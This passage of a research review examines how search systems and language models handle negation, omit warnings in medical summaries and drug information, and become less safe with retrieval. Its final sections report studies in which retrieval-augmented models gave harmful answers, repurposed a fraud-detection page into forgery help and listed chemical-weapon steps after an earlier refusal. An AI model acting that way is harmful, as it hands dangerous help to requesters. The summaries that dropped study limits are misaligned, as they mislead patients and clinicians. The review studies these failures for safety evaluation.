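Two years later, *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment, got almost the same scores for the old models, and added newer ones. Most of the newer single-embedding models still did worse than guessing, including OpenAI's larger model at 22.6 percent. GritLM, which can also generate text, reached 39 percent. Other models built on language models of similar size scored between 13 and 20 percent, so size alone doesn't explain GritLM's score, and the researchers couldn't identify what does.

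Rerankers improved much more. A small one from the company Jina scored 65.2 percent with a tenth of the parameters of the largest MonoT5. The researchers also tried general language models as rerankers, asking each one to order the passages for a query. GPT-4o scored 70.1 percent and o3-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 77.3 percent. Small language models did much worse, and one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 11.4 percent. All of these models are now old, so today's best would probably score higher.

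Rerankers take a lot of computation because they have to read each passage again for every new query. *Rank1* (2025) introduced rerankers that reason before they judge a passage, and its 7-billion-parameter model scored 65.1 percent on NevIR. According to *ReasonIR* (2025), that model can be a few hundred times slower than an embedding model of similar size. That makes it practical only for a shortlist of passages.

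In *Preference Is Not Position*, Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement. They put all 2,081 paragraphs from NevIR's test set into one collection, rather than giving a model the two paragraphs. They searched the collection with embeddings, neural word weights and ordinary word matching at once, then combined the scores into one ranking.

The combined ranking put the right paragraph above its twin for 52.3 percent of single queries, slightly better than chance. But it got both queries right in only 10.8 percent of pairs. If its successes on the two queries had been independent, that figure would have been about 27 percent (0.523 × 0.523), so the ranking mostly kept the same order whichever query it received.

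Reranking the top 20 results helped a great deal:

| Ranking method | Single queries correct | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Combined search | 52.3% | 10.8% |
| Plus BGE, a cross-encoder | 69.8% | 43.4% |
| Plus Qwen3-14B, a language model | 77.5% | 59.0% |

Qwen3 reasoned about each passage and scored it from 0 to 4. It ran for about six and a half hours on one graphics card, or roughly eight seconds per query, while BGE finished a slightly different workload in about six minutes. When Qwen3 gave the two paragraphs different scores, the final order was right 92 percent of the time. For 27 percent of queries it gave them the same score, usually a 4, which was supposed to mean that the passage explicitly met every condition in the query. These ties kept the original search order, which was right about half the time, so they accounted for most of the remaining mistakes.

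### Training on negation and queries that exclude something

An obvious remedy is to train search models on negation. When van den Elsen and colleagues trained models on NevIR's training pairs, an embedding model and ColBERT each rose to around 50 percent, and a MonoT5 cross-encoder rose to around 75 percent.

The embedding model got worse at ordinary search as it got better at handling negation. The version with the best negation results had a mean reciprocal rank of only 0.06 on general web queries. This metric averages 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result, so 1 is perfect. In one example, the model no longer gave enough weight to an exact match on a person's name and ranked pages about other well-known people higher. Choosing a version that balanced both goals raised the web score to 0.20 and lowered the NevIR score by about one point.

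It's also unclear whether the models had learned about negation or just about NevIR. To find out, the researchers used a different test, *ExcluIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Each of its 3,452 queries excludes something, as in "What other sci-fi movies (besides Avengers: Endgame) were released in 2019?" ChatGPT drafted the queries from pairs of related Wikipedia articles, and 17 workers checked and corrected them. For each query, one article is right and the other covers the excluded subject. Each item has only one query, so guessing scores 50 percent. Search models trained on one common question collection scored 51 to 57 percent, and the best model trained on another reached 68 percent.

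Van den Elsen and colleagues trained four models on each of two tests and tried them on the other. Only the MonoT5 cross-encoder improved in both directions. The embedding model, ColBERT and a reranker based on the language model Mistral improved only on the kind of negation they were trained on. The researchers credit MonoT5's size and its ability to read the query and document together. But the Mistral reranker is about 30 times larger and also reads them together, so these two features can't fully explain the result. Every model achieved its best or nearly best results on each test when trained on both at once.

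More recent embedding models still often retrieve documents that a query excludes. Kim, Myung and Han (2026), in *E-SENS*, ran all the ExcluIR queries on 90,406 documents with four models from OpenAI and Qwen. The right document was in the top five for about 94 percent of queries, but the excluded document was also in the top five for 73 to 89 percent. That makes sense for a system that compares subjects, because a query that asks it to leave out Dayton International Airport still names the airport.

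Their remedy needs no training. A language model picks out the unwanted subject and writes it as a separate short query. The system then lowers the score of each document that resembles it:

new score = similarity to the full query − β × similarity to the unwanted subject.

With β at 0.3, the excluded document appeared in the top five for 39 to 54 percent of queries, and the correct document's rank hardly changed. With β at 1, the excluded document almost disappeared, but the system also lost many correct answers, partly because a relevant page may mention the excluded subject in passing.

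This only works when the person searching has said what they don't want. Neither the girl who asked Alexa for a challenge nor the person who searched for what to do after a seizure excluded anything. In both cases the "not" was on the page, so NevIR is closer to their situation than ExcluIR. Even NevIR doesn't fully match the seizure search, because Google had found a suitable page and then copied the wrong part of it.

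### Reading a passage that contains "not"

After a search system finds a passage, a model still has to interpret it correctly. NevIR's paragraphs came from CondaQA, a reading test that Ravichander and colleagues published in 2022. According to *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025), CondaQA's creators had workers rewrite 1,289 Wikipedia passages containing negation. Workers rewrote each passage in three ways, by rephrasing it, by removing the negation, and by changing the negation's scope, which is the part of the text it applies to. For example, "Don't soak the pan overnight" rules out only overnight soaking, while "Don't soak the pan" rules out any soaking.

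A model answers the same question about each version, and the strictest score counts a question only if the model gets it right for every version. As with NevIR's pairs, this prevents a model from scoring well by giving the same answer every time. The test covers over 200 ways to negate something, including "a lack of" and the "un-" in "unlucky", so a program that looked only for "not" would miss many of them. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (September 2026) used the test to compare how well models learn from these different forms.

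*Language models are not naysayers* (Truong et al., 2023) evaluated GPT-3 and other models of the time on six negation tests. According to the summary in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), the models often missed negations, didn't interpret negating words correctly and couldn't reason with them. Larger models did no better, and sometimes worse, unless their developers had also trained them to follow instructions.

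Those models are long out of date, but some current ones still make mistakes with negation. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, took questions that models had answered correctly and added "not", "never" or a similar word. Asked "What is not the capital of Spain?", a model might still reply "Madrid". The eight models repeated their original answer in 37 to 71 percent of cases, including about 40 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna. They repeated it more often when they were more confident in it.

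These questions are unusual, though. People rarely ask what isn't the capital of Spain, so a model could reasonably treat the "not" as a typo. The negation was also in the question rather than in a source, so a model that answers "Madrid" may still correctly interpret a page that warns against holding someone down.

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked inside smaller open models to see why this happens. They gave six models pairs of unfinished sentences, one with a negation (such as "An animal that cannot fly is a") and one without, and checked which of two words each model preferred. The models chose the right word 92 to 97 percent of the time when the sentence had no negation, but 45 to 58 percent of the time when it did. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

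But in more than 95 percent of pairs, adding the negation did shift the model's preference towards the right word, though often not by enough to change its answer. The researchers traced part of the problem to late layers, which favoured words commonly associated with the subject, such as "fly" with "bird". When they switched off the attention in those layers, so that the last word of the prompt could no longer draw on most of the earlier ones, Llama 3.1's score on negated sentences rose from 50.5 to 67.8 percent.

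The same weakness can affect advice. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) asked models whether people in ethical dilemmas should or should not do something. Open-source models supported the action 29 percent of the time when asked whether someone should do it. When asked whether someone should *not* do it, they gave replies that implied support 80 percent of the time. A model that ignored the "not" would reject both statements 71 percent of the time, and its rejections of the second would count as support for the action, which is fairly close to the actual result. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) warns that models can also be inconsistent because they agree with whatever a question proposes, but this would have produced the opposite pattern here. Commercial models were much more consistent.

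The strongest models do well when the task is to reason carefully about negation. *Not What You Meant* (2026) gave models small logic programs and a rule for what "not" meant in them, then checked the models' written reasoning step by step. Three frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, never contradicted the rule in the reasoning that could be checked. Open models varied widely and sometimes reached the right answer without applying the rule correctly.

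Only one of these recent experiments put the negation in retrieved text, and it was small. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, altered passages after a search system had retrieved them and then gave them to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The model repeated swapped names in 15.2 percent of runs and swapped numbers equally often, but it repeated inserted negations in only 1.1 percent. The last figure is a minimum, because the software counted only answers with an explicit negating word. The test used just 37 different questions, mostly about well-known facts. Fasolino also withdrew an earlier ranking of which kind of edit fooled the model most, because the differences were too uncertain and the three methods hadn't altered equal numbers of passages. The negations often spoiled the model's answers even though it seldom repeated them, so the result doesn't show that the model overlooked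 them.

Most of this evidence comes from short texts. CondaQA's passages are about a hundred words long, and each prompt in Zhou and colleagues' study is a single sentence. None of these tests places one important "not" deep in a long document, so they can't show whether a model that reads a paragraph reliably would also catch a warning on page 40 of a manual.

### Search is now the weaker stage

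In systems that use a strong language model to write answers, the first search step now seems to handle negation worse than the answering step. Models that answer from the retrieved text range from poor to very good at it, depending mainly on the model, but embedding models from several developers still respond very little to negation.

Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test in *Coverage Under Contradiction*. They created about 63,000 pairs of documents by having a language model reverse one claim in each original and leave the rest unchanged. In one rewritten document, a child's white blood cell count "often remains elevated" after an infection instead of returning to normal. Recent embedding models from Qwen and Jina scored the original above the reversed version 56 and 52 percent of the time, respectively, and the typical difference in score was about 0.01.

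BM25, a word-matching method from the 1990s, ranked the original higher 69 percent of the time, and 84 percent when the edit was very small. The researchers correctly conclude that it separates the two versions better, but it doesn't interpret negation. It counts matching words and adjusts for length, so its rankings probably reflected small changes in wording. The searches also covered general topics rather than one side of a claim, so neither order was wrong. The more useful finding is that reversing what a document claims barely changes its score in an embedding search.

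Giving two passages about the same subject almost the same score can be harmless, because the system will often fetch both and a good reader can work out which one applies. In Kim and colleagues' results, the right document nearly always reached the top five, usually along with the unwanted one.

The danger is greater when the negation is in a different chunk from the action it forbids. Chunking may separate the steps from a warning in their heading, or from a line like "(Obviously, do NOT attempt this!)" in the penny article. A similarity search would probably rank that line low, but the chunk with the steps matches the question well, so the search returns it without the warning.

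A better reader can't repair that. Let *r* be the chance that the warning reaches the language model and *u* the chance that the model applies a warning it has received. If the model doesn't already know about the danger, the chance of a safe answer is

*r* × *u*.

Suppose the search step finds the warning 60 percent of the time and the model applies it 95 percent of the time when it is found (both figures are invented). The answer is then safe 57 percent of the time. If the model always applied the warning, that would rise only to 60 percent. If the search step instead found the warning 90 percent of the time, it would rise to about 86 percent.

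The right passage also has to rank near the top of the list. Bian and colleagues trained one ranker only on pairs of NevIR paragraphs, and it got better at placing the right paragraph above its twin. But it also pushed the right paragraph down from an average position of 4 to 92. The combined search had placed that paragraph in the top three for 86 percent of queries, while this ranker did so for only 31 percent. A system that passes on only a few chunks would therefore have lost the right paragraph much more often, even though a test of the two paragraphs' order alone would have shown an improvement.

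Rerankers have the same limit. In Bian and colleagues' experiment, both paragraphs were among the top 20 results for 96 percent of queries. For the other 107 queries, the reranker couldn't change the order of the two paragraphs. Their collection held only about 2,000 paragraphs. A search engine's index holds far more text, so a warning could more easily fall outside the top 20.

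## Summaries of studies, clinical notes and drug labels that lose their limits

A language model can process a whole document and still leave its warnings out of a summary. A summary is meant to omit most of the source text, so it is harder to say when an omission is a mistake than it is in a failed search, where the warning never reaches the model.

### Scientific findings turned into general rules

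Scientists usually limit their findings to the people, doses and period they studied. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) tested whether models keep those limits. The study collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, including GPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models summarized 200 abstracts, half from medical journals and half from general science journals, and 100 full medical articles.

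Two experts checked the sources and summaries for three signs of a broad claim:

- **Generic claims** describe a whole category in the present tense, with no word such as "many" to limit them, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- **Present tense** extends a result beyond the people studied. A factor that "was associated with" a lower risk of diabetes becomes one that "lowers the risk".
- **Recommendations** turn a result into advice. One abstract reported results "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet", and the summary said the diet "should be considered".

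If a text contained any of these, Peters and Chin-Yee counted its conclusion as generalised.

In one trial, the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled young people's blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, at either of two weekly doses. Llama 3.3's summary called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary left out the doses, the 26 weeks, the placebo and the finding that the drug had no effect on body mass index, and it used the word "safe", which wasn't in the abstract's conclusion.

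Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a generalised conclusion. The number of summaries with one depended on the model and the request:

| Model | Plain request | Request to work step by step | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made most models worse and, across the study, nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest the request may have backfired, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they didn't test this. The request also didn't mention scope, so a model could follow it and still write in the present tense. That would explain why the request didn't help, but not why generalised conclusions became more likely.

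The exceptions were the three Claude versions, none of which differed significantly from the abstracts. Lowering a model's temperature, which controls how random its wording is, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds by 76 percent. Many chat apps don't let users change that setting.

Medical experts had also summarised the 100 full articles for other doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. Their conclusions were not significantly more general than those in the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries.

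An odds ratio can make a difference sound larger than it is. Generalised conclusions appeared in 65 of 100 ChatGPT-4o summaries and 20 of 100 abstracts. The odds are 65 to 35 and 20 to 80, a ratio of 7.4, but generalised conclusions were only 3.25 times as common in the summaries.

Many of the changes were also small. In the detailed counts for four older models, the number of summaries that introduced a general claim always equalled the number that moved from past to present tense. ChatGPT, for example, changed a finding that coffee "did not result in" significantly more early heartbeats into a claim that it "does not significantly increase" them, which would mislead few readers. The test can also miss serious losses, because a past-tense sentence that left out the dose and the patients' ages would pass.

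The summaries rarely added recommendations, the change that comes closest to turning a cautious source into an instruction. With the plain request, the four older models added a recommendation in 19 of 800 summaries and removed a recommendation in 30.

### Omission and invention in clinical notes

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, measured how often GPT-4 left out or made up information when writing medical notes. They ran 18 experiments, each with 25 transcripts of mock consultations, and varied the prompt or the steps that GPT-4 followed. Two doctors from a group of 50 checked each note against its transcript and the transcript against the note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

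| | Invention | Omission |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of inventions) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

The two error rates aren't directly comparable, because one is a share of the notes and the other a share of the much longer transcripts. Asgari and colleagues conclude that a single invention is more likely to lead to harm than a single omission, but omissions were so much more common that the notes had 3.4 times as many major omissions as major inventions.

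An error was major if it could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. The team rated the risk from major errors with a method based on medical device certification. The method combines how often an error occurs with how severe the harm could be, on a scale from minor injury to several deaths.

About 30 percent of the inventions were negations, in which the note contradicted a fact from the consultation. Most were in the care plan, where notes often give instructions to colleagues or patients. These negations are the closest equivalent here to the seizure snippet, since the note can state the opposite of what the doctor said.

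Specific instructions seemed to work better than the general request for accuracy used in Peters and Chin-Yee's study. In an early prompt, Asgari and colleagues told GPT-4 that every decision was "life or death" and had to be 100 percent accurate. They later dropped that line and asked for "ALL important negations", such as the absence of a fever. Across 25 notes, major omissions fell from 24 to 10 and major fabrications from 4 to 1. The later prompt also had a more detailed template, so the line about negations may not explain all of the improvement. In another series of experiments, changes to the prompt cut major omissions from 61 to 0.

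Splitting the transcript into short facts before writing the note produced more major errors than the "life or death" prompt. Major omissions rose from 24 to 47 and major inventions from 4 to 25. A list of separate facts may lose the connections between them, much as a chunk taken from a document loses its heading.

Notes that clinicians wrote from the transcripts contained slightly more invented material than the model's notes but left out less. The comparison used one 2023 version of GPT-4 and a small set of mock consultations, and all the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product they were improving.

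The earlier study *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* also found mostly omissions. On average, they made up 86.3 percent of errors, additions 10.5 percent and incorrect facts 3.2 percent.

*Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines feedback from a large US hospital system on software that listens to appointments and drafts the notes. Doctors complained that the software left out surgical risks they had discussed with patients, and that its instructions for gradually reducing a medicine lacked detail.

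These complaints don't show how often the notes contain errors. Only 55 of 470 doctors left written feedback, on 467 of 50,123 appointments, and one doctor wrote 151 of the comments. Doctors may also correct a note without reporting the problem, or fail to notice that something is missing. Missing symptoms are harder to spot than invented ones because the doctor has to remember them.

### Why a missing warning is hard to score

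Software that checks summaries often works through their claims one at a time. *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* describes one such check. It splits a note into separate claims, looks for support for each one in the transcript, and calculates

precision = supported claims in the summary ÷ all claims in the summary.

A note that leaves out a drug allergy can score 100 percent, because the software checks only claims that are in the note. To find the omission, a check has to start from the source:

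recall = important source claims kept in the summary ÷ all important claims in the source.

Suppose a leaflet makes five important points about a medicine, and one is that people with a certain muscle disease must not take it. A summary that accurately gives the other four has a precision of 100 percent and a recall of 80 percent. A summary that keeps the warning but leaves out the advice to take the tablets with food has the same recall. If the warning has a weight of six and each other point a weight of one, the first summary's recall falls to 40 percent and the second's rises to 90 percent.

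Somebody has to choose those weights and decide which points are important. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of hospital discharge instructions, defines an omission as missing information that a patient needs for safe and effective care. It gives examples but no error rate, because the researchers considered such errors too difficult to label reliably.

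Another approach is to agree on the important points before writing the summary. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes a model that summarizes heart failure patients' records using a fixed list of items, with links back to the records. In a pilot study, doctors using these summaries often reviewed records faster without losing accuracy. A fixed list makes a missing item obvious, but it can't include a warning nobody anticipated.

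### Omissions in medical advice

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) scored omissions on a much larger scale, though in medical advice rather than summaries. The version updated in July 2026 has 100 cases based on real questions that primary care doctors asked specialists, and 1,000 variants of them. Doctors rated 4,249 possible actions by how much each would help or harm the patient, so the researchers can count the important actions that an answer leaves out.

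Following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the model. Omissions accounted for more than 80 percent of the severe errors. Even the worst model's advice was better than doing nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37 percent of cases. Medical tools that search reference sources before answering had the lowest error rates.

An omission in this evaluation is a useful test, treatment or piece of counselling that the system didn't recommend. An omission doesn't mean that the system read a warning and left it out, so the 80 percent figure doesn't apply to summaries. The automatic grader also often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it.

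*IatroBench* (2026), another test of medical advice, similarly found that all six models it tested scored higher for harm from omissions than for harm from bad recommendations.

*Google’s health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* (Diaz, 2026) reports a more recent study in *Nature* that found safety gaps in 17 percent of a Google health agent's summaries. A safety gap could be a missing warning or a wrong statement, so the figure doesn't show how often the agent leaves warnings out.

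### Summaries that match or beat the experts'

Models often do well when people compare their summaries with human ones. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites research by Van Veen and colleagues on radiology reports and clinical records. The model summaries were comparable to experts' in 45 percent of cases, better in 36 percent and worse in the remaining 19 percent. Readers can't tell from these percentages whether any of the worse summaries had a dangerous omission. The checklist also cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarisation, only one of which analysed the risk to patients from errors.

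*Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries written by specialists with summaries written by language models. Ten specialists each summarized the research on one question. Anthropic's Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 answered the same questions from abstracts found by a search. The specialists then scored summaries from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them, skipping the question they had answered themselves.

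| Average score | Specialists | Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 9.14 | 9.12 | 8.16 | 8.56 |
| Completeness | 8.86 | 8.40 | 8.26 | 7.86 |
| Usefulness | 8.14 | 7.34 | 6.60 | 6.12 |

Sonnet's scores didn't differ significantly from the specialists', and the reviewers picked out the human summary only 64 percent of the time. But with 50 ratings for each author, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. The specialists' summaries also lost the fewest points for leaving out important concepts.

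Reviewers took off one point for each flaw, however serious, so a missing contraindication would have lost a summary one point, the same as an unnecessary sentence, although under a different heading. Two summaries with the same completeness score could therefore carry very different risks.

In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, reviewers rated the model's notes slightly below doctors' for completeness (4.00 against 4.16 out of 5) and further below for patient safety (4.06 against 4.50). Factual mistakes may explain some of the larger safety gap, since the model's notes also scored lower for correctness.

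### Contraindications missing from the source

Even a perfect summary can't include a warning that its source lacks. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, examined how often different kinds of text contain warnings about drugs. For each of 574 drugs, they took three indications (conditions that the drug treats) and three contraindications (conditions in which patients mustn't take it) from a medical database. For example, people with the muscle disease myasthenia gravis mustn't take the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, because it can make their muscles weaker. The researchers then looked for the name of each condition in three kinds of text:

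| Text | Indications named | Contraindications named |
|---|---|---|
| The drug's Wikipedia article | 20.3% | 9.8% |
| Abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research | 26.3% | 11.4% |
| Official US drug labels, available for 472 of the drugs | 23.7% | 22.9% |

All the figures are low partly because the matching was strict. The database often lists a specific form of a disease where the text names only the general one.

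Well-known drugs have longer articles, so the researchers compared each drug's indications with its own contraindications. They then pooled the results into a single odds ratio:

odds ratio = Σ(*I*⁺ × *C*⁻ ÷ *N*) ÷ Σ(*I*⁻ × *C*⁺ ÷ *N*).

Here *I*⁺ and *I*⁻ are the numbers of a drug's indications that the text includes and omits, *C*⁺ and *C*⁻ are the same counts for contraindications, and *N* is the total of all four. If an article includes two of three indications and one of three contraindications, that drug adds 4 ÷ 6 to the first sum and 1 ÷ 6 to the second, so its odds ratio alone would be 4. A ratio of 1 would mean equal coverage of indications and contraindications. Across all the drugs, the ratio was 2.43 for Wikipedia, 2.77 for PubMed and 1.05 for the labels.

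Rayeed and colleagues think the sources' different purposes may explain the gap. Encyclopedias tend to describe what a drug is used for, and clinical research mostly tests whether treatments work, but US regulations require labels to cover both benefits and risks. Searching for papers about harms raised PubMed's coverage of contraindications by only 1.2 points.

A summary could therefore reproduce everything in a Wikipedia article and still omit most of the drug's contraindications. Comparing the summary with the article wouldn't reveal the omission, even if the comparison measured recall. The AI Overviews on liver tests failed differently, by leaving out the patient's age and sex.

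A search system can also miss contraindications by fetching only the label's "Contraindications" section. That section listed only 2.6 percent of the contraindications in the sample. Most of the others on the labels appeared under headings such as "Boxed Warning" and "Warnings and Precautions".

Models also recall contraindications less accurately than indications. Rayeed and colleagues tested five sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 on picking the right condition from five options, without any text to consult. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy on indications rose from 31.5 to 49.8 percent. Accuracy on contraindications never exceeded 27.2 percent, when guessing would score 20. A shortage of written warnings in the training data could explain this, but the researchers couldn't check that data.

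They then gave three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters harder questions and a passage from Wikipedia or PubMed. When the passage named the right condition, accuracy rose by 14.2 points for contraindications and 11.1 for indications. The models could use a written warning at least as well as a written benefit. But the researchers had built the passages around mentions of the right condition, and a real search system wouldn't know that condition in advance.

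Replacing that text with a passage from the drug's label raised accuracy from 40.0 to 55.8 percent on the 135 contraindication questions whose answers were in the label, so these small models still missed 44 percent of them. On the other 211 questions, accuracy fell by 4.9 points. Across all 346 questions, accuracy rose by only about 3 points. Some of the fall may be harmless, because the models could choose "Not enough information to tell", which the test didn't count as correct.

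## Unsafe answers from safe documents: the Bloomberg study and RAG-Safety-Bench

A document can also help produce a harmful answer even when none of its text is left out. Suppose a bank publishes a page that teaches its staff to recognise forged invoices. Someone asks a chatbot how to forge an invoice that a bank will accept. The chatbot retrieves the page and turns each sign of forgery into a mistake to avoid. The answer uses the page's facts to help someone commit the fraud that the page was meant to prevent.

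The person who searched for help with a seizure wanted to protect someone, and the source would have helped if Google had quoted it properly. In the invoice example, the harmful purpose comes from the question. The forger would find the list just as useful if the chatbot included the page's heading, "How to spot a forged invoice", so the chatbot has to recognise that purpose and either refuse or offer something safer.

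*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example. A language model on its own refuses to explain how to track someone's location without their consent. But a search agent, a model that writes its own search queries and reads the results, may fetch court cases about such tracking and condense them into a useful guide.

A model can't judge safety by topic alone. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) built 115 sets of requests, each with a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task, and tested 20 models on them without retrieval. The models were less consistently safe when a task called for an explanation or troubleshooting than when it called for a plan. An explanation of how something fails can be as useful to an attacker as a list of steps, and pages about detecting fraud consist largely of such explanations.

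With ambiguous requests, keeping the answer general didn't make it reliably safe. Models did better when they turned the request into a safer task and answered that one in detail. For the invoice question, that could mean explaining how a business can protect its own invoices from forgers.

### Eleven models with and without documents

The best-known study of this problem is *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), from the financial data company Bloomberg. It tested eleven language models on more than 5,000 harmful questions. Each model answered each question twice, once from its training alone and once with passages retrieved from Wikipedia, and software judged whether the answers were safe.

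Retrieval made most of the models less safe. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3 percent of the questions without retrieval and 9.2 percent with it. Many people had expected the opposite, because retrieval gives a model trusted text to work from and reduces invented content.

One possible explanation is that the search fetched dangerous documents. But 94.7 percent of the retrieved documents were safe, according to Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, a follow-up study. That average doesn't rule out the explanation by itself. If each question brought back five documents and the unsafe ones were spread at random, the share of questions with at least one unsafe document would be

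1 − 0.947⁵ = 24 percent.

The stronger evidence is that An and colleagues also found unsafe answers when a safe model had received only safe documents.

They treated a model's skill at using documents as a separate factor. A model that can't find the relevant sentence in a passage will give fewer harmful answers, but only because it gives fewer useful answers of any kind. Such a model would look safe in a test but become more dangerous as its reading improved.

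Safe documents can lead to unsafe answers in at least two ways. The model may put their contents to a new use, as with the invoices. Or the documents may introduce the subject and the model may then answer from its training, even if told to use only the documents. An and colleagues suggested this second explanation. A citation check would catch answers drawn from training, because the harmful details wouldn't be in any source, but it could easily pass an answer that repurposed the bank's page.

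### Filtering the documents barely helped

Zhan and colleagues found the same general pattern with other models. They compared a model on its own with two ways of adding Wikipedia passages. In one, the system always searched for the user's question. In the other, the model could decide whether to search and what to search for. These are the shares of harmful answers to 313 harmful requests:

| Model | No retrieval | Always searches | Decides for itself |
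|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 31.3% | 70.4% | 52.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 14.3% | 51.0% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 8.8% | 17.3% | 7.9% |
| Mistral-NeMo, 8 billion | 1.9% | 11.4% | 11.2% |

The largest Qwen model was no less safe as a search agent than on its own, so retrieval doesn't have to make a model less safe. Retrieval changed little on a set of requests written to trick models, because most of the models already gave harmful answers to most of those requests without it.

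Training the 7-billion-parameter model to answer factual questions with search raised the share of requests that got harmful answers from 27.3 to 36.3 percent. Removing unsafe documents from its search results then lowered that share only to 35.2 percent, and blocking unsafe queries lowered it to 31.1 percent. Training the original model on factual questions and harmful requests together, with rewards for correct facts, safe and helpful answers, and safe queries, reduced the share to 0.2 percent. This version answered factual questions about as well as the one trained only on factual questions.

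*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* proposes that the documents' contents hardly matter. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found that a small Llama model refused fewer harmful requests after receiving a single retrieved document. Fetching more documents made only a small further difference, and better searching didn't make the model less safe, even when it nearly tripled the share of relevant documents found. The researchers suggest that the model stops judging the request and instead treats it as a task of gathering and summarising information. The agents' instructions to search and answer may also outweigh their safety training. Adding a safety reminder to the instructions helped somewhat but usually didn't restore the original refusal rate.

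### Testing the documents and the length separately

If retrieval itself were the cause, unrelated documents should weaken a model too. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested this. They had Claude write harmful questions that particular Wikipedia articles could help answer, then gave 346 of them to five open models in four ways:

- with no documents
- with one article that contained at least part of the answer
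- with articles on the same subject that didn't contain the answer, usually three
- with articles on unrelated subjects such as gardening, usually three

They chose the articles themselves, so a poor search engine couldn't make a model look safe by missing the dangerous one. The first measure was how often a response gave away the specific harmful information:

| Model | No documents | Article with the answer | Related articles | Unrelated articles |
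|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Three safety classifiers also rated each response, which counted as unsafe if at least two flagged it. By this measure too, every model was least safe with the article containing the answer and safest with unrelated articles. With related articles, Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about as safe as they were without documents, or safer. Phi was slightly less safe but still gave few unsafe responses, while Qwen was clearly less safe.

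In one case, Qwen refused a question about a chemical weapon when it had no documents. When given related articles, it correctly noted that they didn't contain the information, but then listed steps of its own. When given unrelated articles, it noted the same thing and gave no steps. This fits the idea that related text can lead a model to reveal dangerous knowledge from its training.

The results support harmful information in the documents, rather than length alone, as the main cause of unsafe answers. The better evidence against length is that the most harmful condition supplied only one article, of at most about 12,000 characters, while the related articles usually came in threes. The low scores with unrelated articles are weaker evidence, because the prompt told the models to use only the documents. A model given three articles about gardening had nothing to answer from, so any weakening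 of its safety training could have gone unseen. The unrelated articles could also be short. In one published example they totaled about 8,300 characters, compared with about 33,900 for the related ones.

Safe documents can still make a model less safe, as the Bloomberg study found, but whether they do depends on the model. The two studies may also have defined safe documents differently. Many of the articles with answers were ordinary encyclopedia entries that a filter might have passed, but Indira Saravanan and Fraser counted them as unsafe because of the question being asked. If the Bloomberg software classified documents without considering the question, some of its safe documents may have contained answers too.

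The five models are small, and the researchers left out commercial ones because the questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. The results therefore don't show how the best current models behave.

### Refusing because the answer isn't there

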